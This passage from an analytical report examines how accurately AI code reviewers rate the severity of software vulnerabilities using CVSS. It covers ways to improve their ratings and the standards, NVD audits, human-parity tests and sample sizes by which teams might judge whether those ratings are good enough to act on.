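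Scoring only the demonstrated effect can also push a rating too low, because researchers often prove that they can run commands on a server by doing something harmless, such as making it pause for ten seconds or create an empty file. Both models avoided this mistake on two reports because a separate field named the attacker's new capability. But on the file-overwriting report, Haiku scored only the harmless file that the demonstration had created, which gave a rating of 4.0. The right effect to score is somewhere between what the demonstration did and the worst outcome anyone can imagine, and CVSS doesn't define exactly where.

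FIRST allows a separate score, called a chained score, for an attack that combines flaws. Suppose one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effect if a user clicks something (6.3), and another lets an ordinary user of a machine take it over (7.8). An analyst can score each flaw alone and then give the combination its own score of 8.8. An AI reviewer could do the same with a suspected account takeover, as long as it names the second flaw that the attack depends on.

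### Allow "undetermined"

A model that has to answer every question will guess when the report doesn't contain the answer. In the four-report trial, the prompt let the two models mark a metric as undetermined, and both did so for Attack Vector and Privileges Required on all three reports about libraries, where the answers depend on the program that uses the library.

The option doesn't produce a rating. The standard defines a score only when all the base metrics have values, according to FIRST's guide to its online calculator, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System v3.1*. A tool can report a range instead, but the range may be too wide to help. If all three impact metrics are High, and the tool can't tell whether the attack is Network or Local or what privileges it needs, the score could be anywhere from 6.7 to 9.8, which covers three severity bands.

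Models can also overuse the "undetermined" option. With the rearranged reports, Haiku's undetermined answers rose from 10 to 26 out of 32. When the models gave a best guess alongside the flag, the guesses were inconsistent. Opus assumed a network attack for one library and a local attack for another. A written policy, such as always assuming the reasonable worst case for libraries, would make the guesses consistent, but they could still be wrong.

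Semgrep, a code scanner that *FIKA* (2026) uses as a baseline, provides a precedent from a related task. It sorts known flaws in third-party libraries into reachable, undetermined and unreachable.

Whoever settles the open answers may still decide wrongly after seeing the model's evidence. Pan and colleagues gave eight security practitioners a model's CVSS answers for 40 flaws, with supporting evidence. The model's answer differed from the NVD's on 36 metrics, and the practitioners chose the NVD's answer on only 12. In 18 of the other 24 cases, the researchers thought that the public information was too limited or that the NVD might be wrong. Every practitioner saw the model's answer, so the study can't show how many they would have got right without it. They rated the evidence behind the wrong answers as factual but less relevant, so a reviewer should check both that a quoted fact is true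 and that it supports the answer.

### Supply the project's rules and deployment facts

Sometimes the information needed to rate a vulnerability exists, but the model wasn't given it. One report that Pan and colleagues studied describes file permissions that change during synchronisation, which doesn't establish whether the attack is local or remote. The project is Nextcloud's desktop client, which synchronises files with a cloud server, so the correct attack vector is Network. Knowing this raises the severity score. Adding context should therefore make ratings more accurate, but won't always lower them.

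The measured gains are modest. Pan and colleagues trained a small model to score vulnerability reports and tested it on about 645 of them. Adding a summary of what each project does raised the F1 score for severity from 0.646 to 0.672. Jiang and colleagues had found a similar benefit when they added evidence from the surrounding code. They also tested every pairing of three language models that gathered the evidence with three small models that picked the answers, and accuracy rose in all nine.

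Scoring rules help too, especially when they come with examples. Pan and colleagues gave general-purpose models the official definition of each metric, and the models got 11 of the 72 Scope answers right. With similar cases from FIRST's published examples added, they got 59 right. The gain across all eight metrics was smaller, and the models still did worse than an older system trained specifically for the task. A project such as curl, which has its own severity levels, would probably benefit more from giving the reviewer a few dozen past decisions with reasons than a page of definitions.

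OpenAI reports a far larger improvement for Codex Security, its scanner that works from an editable threat model. In March 2026, it said it had cut the rate of findings with overstated severity by more than 90% during the private beta. It didn't publish the starting rate, say who decided that a rating was too high, or report how many ratings had become too low. Lowering every label by one band could achieve the same reduction. The figure also covers everything that changed during the beta, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the threat model.

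Learning from users' severity changes should help the tool match a team's priorities, but if an overworked team habitually lowers ratings to clear its queue, the tool could learn that habit as well.

When deployment facts change a severity score, the adjusted score should appear beside the base score so readers can see both. FIRST gives the example of a database flaw with a base score of 6.4. If the analyst is confident that the database is on a secure network that the internet can't reach, the environmental score is 5.4. Keeping both scores lets the team return to 6.4 if someone later moves the database.

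### Check reachability by program analysis

Program analysis can supply evidence that outside input cannot reach a flaw, which helps justify a low rating. A reachability tool traces which functions call which, starting from the places where outside input enters, and checks whether any path leads to the vulnerable code. Under FIRST's guidance, a product that includes a vulnerable library but never calls the faulty function scores zero for that flaw.

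Many reported flaws may be unreachable. *CAPE* (Podder, Koscinski and Ray, 2026) ran an ordinary scanner on 30 open-source applications, most built around AI agents, and got 6,138 reports of known flaws in the libraries they used. Its analysis found no path to 43.3% of these flaws, with a share of 53.0% for JavaScript or TypeScript projects and 27.4% for Python projects. The paper concludes that nobody could trigger the flaws with no path in the running application. That is a little too strong, because programs in these languages can choose which function to call while they run, and static analysis can miss such calls. The results also cover only flaws in libraries, and an AI reviewer reading a project's own code may find a smaller share unreachable.

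*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compared two ways of making the final decision on warnings about the Linux kernel. When a language model set up the relevant code and a conventional analyser decided whether the error could occur, the system removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms without discarding a confirmed bug. When the language model decided, it removed more false alarms but discarded 27.5% to 45.0% of the confirmed bugs. The percentages imply that there were only about 40 confirmed bugs, so although the analyser discarded none, its true rate of discarding real bugs could still be up to about 7%. The test also concerned whether bugs were real, not how severe they were.

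*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that models accept false assurances from analysis tools more readily than false alarms, so a wrong "unreachable" verdict is the most dangerous input. Having the model check each of the tool's claims separately helped one of the two models in the study. No analysis of the code can show who holds a password or which optional services a customer runs.

### Recalibrate the labels

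Statistical recalibration leaves the reviewer alone and changes how people read its labels. A team compares past labels with reference ratings and works out what each label has been worth. In Anthropic's table of 1,868 findings, the 302 that Claude labeled critical divide as follows:

| Firm's rating | Share of Claude's critical labels |
|---|---|
| Critical | 56% |
| High | 36% |
| Medium | 3% |
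| Low | 5% |

A team can report these percentages with each new critical label, which is more honest than reporting the label alone. Calculating them requires the reviewer's original label, which Anthropic keeps on record.

The percentages apply equally to all 302 findings, so they can't identify the 132 that the firms lowered. They don't change the order of the queue either, since every critical finding gets the same adjustment.

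Replacing labels to recalibrate Claude's ratings of the 27 published CVEs improves agreement mostly by making the labels less informative. The reference rating was high for five of the eight flaws that Claude called critical, so the best single replacement for "critical" is "high". That change raises the number of matches from 13 to 17. But 23 of the 27 flaws are now labeled high, including the one that really was critical, and labeling all 27 high would have matched 16.

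The right adjustment also depends on the data. In the larger table, "critical" is still the most likely rating for a finding that Claude calls critical, so the same method would not change the label. A team therefore needs reference ratings for its own code, and new ones whenever the vendor changes the model.

Adjusting separately for each type of flaw could recover some detail, because the reviewer may be reliable about login checks but not file uploads. That takes a lot of data, and ten of the 11 most common flaw types in the bounty study had only 5 to 18 reports each.

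### Whether to leave an upward lean

Some overstatement may be worth keeping. If checking a finding costs c and ignoring a serious flaw costs L, checking is worthwhile when the probability p that the flaw is serious satisfies:

- p × L > c

If a check takes an hour and missing a critical flaw does as much harm as losing 50 hours of work, the team should check any finding with more than a 2% chance of being critical. The firms rated about 9% of the findings Claude marked low as critical, so even those would be worth checking. A reviewer that rounds doubtful cases up makes such checks more likely. The CVSS SIG builds similar caution into base scores.

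The argument assumes that the team has time for every check that passes the test, and many teams don't. By November 2026, outside firms had reviewed only about one in six of Claude's candidate flaws, and Anthropic says human review limits the rate of disclosure. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. OpenAI writes that open-source maintainers complain of too many low-quality reports.

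In a long queue, time spent on an overstated finding delays work on something more serious. Suppose a team has time for only 189 of the 1,868 findings, the number that the firms rated critical. With perfect labels, it would reach every critical flaw. If it picked at random from the 302 findings that Claude labeled critical, it would reach about 106 critical flaws, and the other 83 would have to wait.

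Podder and colleagues measured this delay with public CVSS scores, which also lean toward the worst case. When they sorted each application's flaws by CVSS score, the first one confirmed as exploitable was at position 16.9 on average. Sorting with reachability and other evidence from the installed code moved it to position 3.4. Their system uses much of the same evidence to rank flaws and to judge whether they are exploitable, so part of this improvement may come from that overlap.

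The harm also depends on which findings are overrated. If a reviewer rated everything half a band too high, the order of the queue would barely change, and a team could still start at the top. The models in the bounty study rated low-severity flaws as medium or high, so a team working through the queue can't tell them apart from the more serious ones. A team that wants extra caution would do better to lower its threshold for checking a finding than to inflate the ratings, so that the ratings still show what to check first.

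## What standard an AI reviewer's ratings should meet

An AI reviewer's severity ratings can meet one standard and fail another, so their error rate alone doesn't show whether they are good enough to use. A team could require the ratings to agree with an authority such as the NVD, to be as good as a human rater's, or to be accurate enough for the decision that depends on them.

### Agreement with an authority

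NIST already has a formal test of whether an outsider's severity ratings agree with its own. It designed the test for CNAs, because its analysts scored flaws by hand and it couldn't keep hiring as the number of CVEs grew. Byers, Waltermire and Turner (2020), in *Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process (CVMAP) for CVE Numbering Authorities*, describe a system in which CNAs supply the scores and NVD analysts audit them. It works like this:

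1. A CNA includes a CVSS vector when it publishes a CVE.
2. An NVD analyst chooses a vector from the public information, and a second, usually more experienced, analyst reviews it.
3. Software compares the two vectors one metric at a time, over the last 40 CVEs that the CNA scored or updated. CVSS 3.1 has eight base metrics, so there are 320 comparisons.
4. The share of answers that match sets the CNA's acceptance level.

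The thresholds come from NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*, and NVD's *Understanding Acceptance Levels* explains what a CNA gains by reaching them.

| Level | Matching answers out of 320 | How the NVD treats the CNA's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Fewer than 224 (under 70%) | Shows them beside its own |
| Contributor | 224 or more (70%) | Shows them beside its own |
| Provider | 304 or more (95%) | Counts them as equal to its own and audits at least one in ten |

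A CNA that falls below its level has 30 days to improve before it can lose that level. The process also requires enough cases. In February 2026, HackerOne had matched 64 of 80 answers (80%), but these came from only ten CVEs. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 02/25/2026* (2026) still lists it at Reference.

GitHub, which issues CVEs for many open-source projects, matched 245 of 320 answers (76.6%) in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/06/2025* (2025), which makes it a Contributor. The sample covers only 40 flaws, so the figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points and can change quickly. GitHub's rate rose from 78.1% in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/23/2026* (2026) to 82.5% four days later in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/27/2026* (2026).

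### What a high matching rate can hide

By mid-July the agreement rate had risen slightly to 82.8%, or 265 of 320, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 07/16/2026* (2026). However, only three of the 40 complete vectors matched. Under the CVSS formula, GitHub and the NVD put 19 of the 40 flaws in the same severity band. The NVD's band was higher for 17 flaws and lower for four.

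Most of the disagreement in severity came from differences on a single metric. For five flaws, the two vectors differed only on Availability. GitHub had marked it Low, but NVD analysts marked it High because the record listed no limiting factors, which raised the score from 5.3 (medium) to 7.5 (high). An acceptance audit would count each of these flaws as seven matches out of eight metrics, even though its severity rating changed.

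The 70% threshold is also close to what a tool could reach without reading anything. A script that gave every flaw in the July report the most common NVD answer for each of the eight metrics would match 206 of 320 answers, or 64%, which is 18 answers short of Contributor. The 95% threshold is much harder to reach, but it still allows 16 mismatches. If each one fell in a different flaw and changed its band, a Provider would have the wrong band for 40% of the flaws it rated.

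Several models would probably pass as Contributors. GPT-5 matched 79.0% of the published answers in the study by Jafarikhah and colleagues, and the small tuned model in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* matched 87.9%. Even the word-counting program in that study matched 86.5% on a sample of 2,000 flaws. These figures can't be compared directly with GitHub's, because the flaws were different, GPT-5 was graded against the CVE List, which often carries a CNA's own vector, and the tuned model and the word counter had both been trained on tens of thousands of NVD records.

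A pass would mean little to someone who acts on the labels. The tuned model labeled 7,568 of the test flaws critical, while the NVD rated 4,800 critical, and fewer than half of the model's critical labels were right. A buyer who saw only the 87.9% figure would not know this.

Judging a tool by how well it matches an authority also rewards it for copying the authority's habits, such as the NVD's practice of assuming the worst when a record lacks detail. It doesn't test whether the ratings are consistent, either. NVD's *CVE Naming Authority Status* lists Microsoft at Provider level, although Microsoft's vectors conflicted in 75 of the 159 groups of near-identical CVEs that researchers compared.

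### Whether the acceptance process still runs

NIST stopped routinely adding a second score in April 2026 but was still publishing audits three months later. All 40 flaws in GitHub's July report have 2026 identifiers, so the audits cover new flaws, not just the backlog. However, the audits' results no longer have much effect.

VulnCheck matched 77.8% of answers, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/16/2026* (2026), and VulDB matched 65.3%, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 01/30/2026* (2026). Both were still Providers, though VulDB's rate was too low even for a Contributor. One reason is that NIST has suspended demotions "until further notice", citing delays in its own work.

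The April change also removed most of the advantage of a higher level. NVD analysts used to score every flaw from a Reference or Contributor CNA themselves, but NIST now generally leaves a CNA's score alone whatever the CNA's level. A CNA that has never passed the test therefore usually gets the treatment once reserved for Providers.

The audited flaws are probably a skewed sample as well. According to NIST, an analyst may add a second score after noticing that the existing one lacks support, and users can ask for one. Both routes favour scores that somebody already doubts. GitHub's reports are consistent with this skew. If mismatches were spread at random over the answers, about five complete vectors should have matched in September 2025 and about nine in July 2026. Five matched in the September report, but only three in the July one. Two reports can't prove that selection caused the gap,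 but a CNA's matching rate from before April can't safely be compared with one from after it.

Parts of the design are still worth copying for AI reviewers. The NVD publishes each disagreement, usually with a short reason, and it planned to keep auditing CNAs after they reached the top level. A company could audit its AI reviewer the same way, with its own security staff as the authority. It would also need to check severity bands as well as individual answers, and to withdraw trust if the results got worse.

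### Parity with human raters

One argument for parity with human raters is that people often disagree. In the 2024 survey of CVSS users, two people put the same flaw in the same severity band only about 41% of the time. So no reviewer can match everyone, and requiring near-perfect agreement with one analyst would mean requiring the tool to copy that analyst's habits. Another argument is that a company that would otherwise pay a person to rate the findings is no worse off with a tool that does it equally well.

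To test parity, a team has at least two people rate the same findings and checks whether the AI agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. This is a lower bar than it sounds. Suppose 60% of analysts would rate a flaw high and 40% would rate it medium:

- Chance that two analysts agree = 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%
- Chance that an analyst agrees with a tool that always gives the popular answer = 60%

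A tool that gives the most popular answer can agree with the participants more often than they agree with one another, without rating the flaws more accurately. The most popular answer for Scope was wrong on both cross-site scripting flaws in the survey. A script that labeled all eight survey flaws medium could have matched as many as 42% of the participants' ratings, about as often as the participants matched one another. A parity test therefore needs kappa and separate counts of overratings and underratings, as well as the agreement rate.

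Another objection is that some human disagreement is legitimate. For example, a Linux distributor may rate a flaw lower than the original project does because the distributor's version has an extra protection. A tool that picked between the two ratings at random would produce as much disagreement without a good reason. Testers should give everyone the same facts about the code and where it runs before using human disagreement as the allowance for an AI's errors. Some of the disagreement will disappear, and the AI's ratings should differ from people's by no more than people's ratings still differ from each other.

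The most important objection for oversight is that a single model repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used. Suppose 100 companies each employ a different analyst, and each analyst independently has a 10% chance of underrating a certain kind of flaw. About ten companies will underrate it, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose all 100 use the same model, and there is a 10% chance that the model has this blind spot. The average is still ten companies, but there is now a 10% chance that all 100 underrate the flaw and a 90% chance that none do.

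The difference matters because companies share so much software. If ten of 100 analysts underrate a flaw in a widely used library, some of the other 90 will probably report it, and everyone gets the fix. If all 100 companies rely on the same model and it rates the flaw low, there may be nobody left to report it. An attacker who learned that the model underrates that kind of flaw could also look for it at all 100 companies. Buying from different vendors helps less than it should, because Jafarikhah and colleagues found that six models from five companies often got the same CVEs wrong.

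Human errors cancel out only partly, since people share training and misconceptions. For example, most participants in the 2024 survey said they rate a realistic scenario instead of the reasonable worst case that the rules call for. When an AI reviewer makes the same error for every customer, the vendor can correct it for all of them at once. But somebody has to notice the error first, and a flaw wrongly rated low attracts little attention.

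The choice of human comparison changes the result too. Participants in the survey said that three people typically take part in a real assessment. If each of three people has a 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time:

- Chance that the majority is wrong = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

An AI that is as accurate as one analyst would then make about twice as many errors as the team it replaced. Running it three times wouldn't make it as accurate as the team if it makes the same mistakes on every run.

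Matching human raters is a reasonable standard when an AI takes over the rating from them and the rest of the process stays the same. It doesn't justify removing a check that came after the rating. Companies tolerate unreliable human ratings partly because another person usually looks at the code later.

### Fitness for the decision

The remaining standard asks whether the ratings lead to good decisions. The cost rule from the previous section gives a way to check. If a look costs c, missing a critical flaw costs L, and p is the chance that a finding with a given label is critical, a person should look whenever:

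- p > c ÷ L

If people catch only a share d of the critical flaws they examine, the threshold rises to c ÷ (d × L). L should include only the loss that their examination would prevent, so if a later test would catch half of these flaws anyway, L is half as large.

The table of 1,868 findings gives p for each of Claude's labels, using the outside firms' ratings as the reference. The last column gives 1 ÷ p. A finding with that label is worth checking if missing a critical flaw would be more than 1 ÷ p times as bad as spending the effort on one check.

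| Claude's label | Critical according to the firms | Chance of being critical | A look pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 of 302 | 56% | 2 looks |
| High | 14 of 1,128 | 1.2% | 81 looks |
| Medium | 2 of 404 | 0.5% | 202 looks |
| Low | 3 of 34 | 8.8% | 11 looks |

If checking a finding takes one hour and missing a critical flaw leads to 100 hours of emergency work, the threshold for checking is 1%. By that rule, the team should check every finding labeled critical, high or low and skip the medium ones. Nobody should adopt that policy, because although the rule is sound, the figure it uses for low findings comes from an odd sample.

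The sample is weak because it has only 34 findings, and the low-rated findings that reached a firm were probably unusual. The interval of about 3% to 23% puts the break-even point between four and 33 looks. Another sample suggests a lower rate. Claude's scanner rated 44 findings in curl as low, and the project's team found none of them critical, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. However, curl is a single, unusually well-tested project.

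The rule also counts only critical flaws as worth catching. A team that would be almost as unhappy to miss a high-severity flaw should count those too. In that case, 8.7% of the findings Claude labels medium are serious flaws, meaning high or critical, and a medium finding is worth checking if missing a serious flaw is more than about 12 times as bad as spending the time on one check.

### Ordering a repair queue

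When severity labels only set the order of repairs, a person eventually looks at every finding, provided they get through the whole queue. A flaw rated too low waits longer, so L is only the harm done during the delay, not the full harm of a missed flaw.

A reviewer's ratings should put the more serious of two flaws first. If one flaw is picked at random from those the firms rated critical and another from those they rated high, Claude's labels put the critical one first 82% of the time, tie them 15% of the time and reverse them 3% of the time. The labels therefore sort these findings well, even though the firms lowered 44% of Claude's critical labels, but they probably do worse on everything Claude reports.

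Teams can start with imperfect ratings for this use, because they see the mistakes as they work through the queue and can record them.

### Blocking a merge

A merge is the step that adds a proposed change to the main code. If a severity label can block a merge, an overstated label means an engineer has to stop at once, investigate, and persuade somebody to lift the block. The cost c then also includes the delay to the release.

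The number of mistaken blocks depends heavily on which severity labels a team allows to block a merge. If only critical labels did, 132 of the 302 blocks in Anthropic's table would be for flaws that the firms rated lower, and 19 of the 189 flaws that the firms rated critical would get through. If high labels also blocked merges, and the team wanted to stop every flaw rated high or above, only 57 of 1,430 blocks would be mistaken. In Anthropic's count from May, which is less selective, nearly a third of such blocks would be mistaken. A team that gets this many unnecessary blocks may start to lift them without reading the findings.

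A blocking rule also needs labels that stay the same from run to run, because a developer can run the reviewer again. If a flaw has a 90% chance of getting a blocking label on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs lets it through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most tools run again whenever someone edits the change, so this can happen even if the developer means no harm. Keeping the block in place until a person clears it or the team fixes the flaw would prevent this.

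Flaws that the AI reviewer rates too low are not blocked, but in most companies a colleague still reviews the change before it merges. That colleague may not be looking for security problems, so the review is only partial protection.

### Letting low-rated changes pass without review

Some teams may want to go further and let a change merge without human review if the AI finds nothing above low. This saves the most time, but it is also where understating severity does the most harm. When ratings are used to order a repair queue, an understated flaw is fixed late, and when they are used to block merges, a colleague may still catch it. Without human review, the flaw goes straight into the product, and L is all the harm it causes.

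Ratings that are too low are also hard to detect. An engineer who loses an afternoon to an overstated finding will complain, but nobody will complain about a critical flaw rated low until an attacker or another researcher finds it. A vendor that tunes its reviewer on complaints will therefore lower its ratings, which could make the product more pleasant to use but increase the danger in this particular use.

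Suppose a review takes half an hour and a critical flaw in production takes up 500 hours of work. Under the rule, people can skip the review only if fewer than 0.1% of the passed changes contain a critical flaw. To show that, a team would have to check about 3,000 passed changes and find no critical flaws. The 34 low findings in Anthropic's table and the 44 in curl are far too few.

The test has to sample from all the changes that would pass, including those with no findings. Many would pass because the AI found nothing, and some of those will contain flaws it missed. Checking only the findings rated low wouldn't reveal these flaws, because the AI never reported them.

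A team could reduce L before it skips any reviews by limiting the shortcut to code that handles no outside input and no sensitive data, and keeping human review for login checks and anything an outsider can reach. It should also have a person review a random sample of the passed changes, much as the NVD planned to audit one in ten submissions from its Providers. If 10,000 changes pass each year, a 10% audit gives 1,000 checks a year, so reaching 3,000 would take three years. If the model changes every few months, the team would never reach 3,000 checks on any one version, which is a good reason to keep this use narrow.

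### How many findings a test needs

For a label that is right about half the time, the number of findings needed depends on the margin of error E that the team will accept. With 95% confidence and Claude's 56% as the expected share upheld:

- n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²
- n = 3.84 × 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 0.05² = about 380

An evaluation needs about 380 findings labeled critical to estimate within five percentage points what share of such findings are upheld, and more if many of them come from the same projects.

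Most buyers will never collect 380 critical labels. OpenAI reported that Codex Security produced 792 critical findings in 1.2 million commits, and at that rate a buyer would need about 575,000 commits. Only the vendor has enough cases, so it should publish the large test, and the buyer can run a smaller one on its own code to see whether the result is similar.

Comparing two versions of a model also takes a large sample. If the share of critical labels upheld rose from 56% to 66%, a team would need about 370 critical labels from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The team would need fewer if both versions rated the same findings, because differences between the findings would then not affect the comparison.

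### What to require

Someone who buys an AI reviewer, or who has to approve its use, should ask for the following before people act on its severity labels:

- Security staff or an outside firm should re-rate a random sample from every severity band without seeing the AI's label. The NVD's audits since April 2026 don't meet this condition, because an analyst who steps in when a score looks unsupported has already seen the score. If changes will pass without review, the sample should include changes with no findings.
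- The reviewer should publish a CVSS vector with each rating and a short reason for each answer. *Narratives Mislead* recalculates each score from the model's own vector, which separates errors of judgment from errors of arithmetic. Outsiders can't do that with a bare label. Projects that don't use CVSS should get the reviewer's reasons in terms of their own severity levels.
- The vendor should report results for each label as a full table of counts, and say who supplied the reference ratings. One overall percentage is not enough, and neither is a matching rate for individual CVSS answers.
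- The test should have enough cases for the decision: about 380 critical labels for a margin of five points, and about 3,000 passed changes with no critical flaw to support a claim that fewer than 0.1% contain one.
- The vendor or the buyer should repeat the test after each change to the model, its instructions or its severity definitions. A private set of findings with reference ratings makes this cheap, because only the AI has to rate them again. The set needs new findings from time to time, since public flaws end up in training data.
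- The buyer should decide in advance what happens if the results get worse, such as restoring human review of low-rated changes the same day. VulDB kept its Provider status at 65.3% because NIST had stopped enforcing its own threshold.
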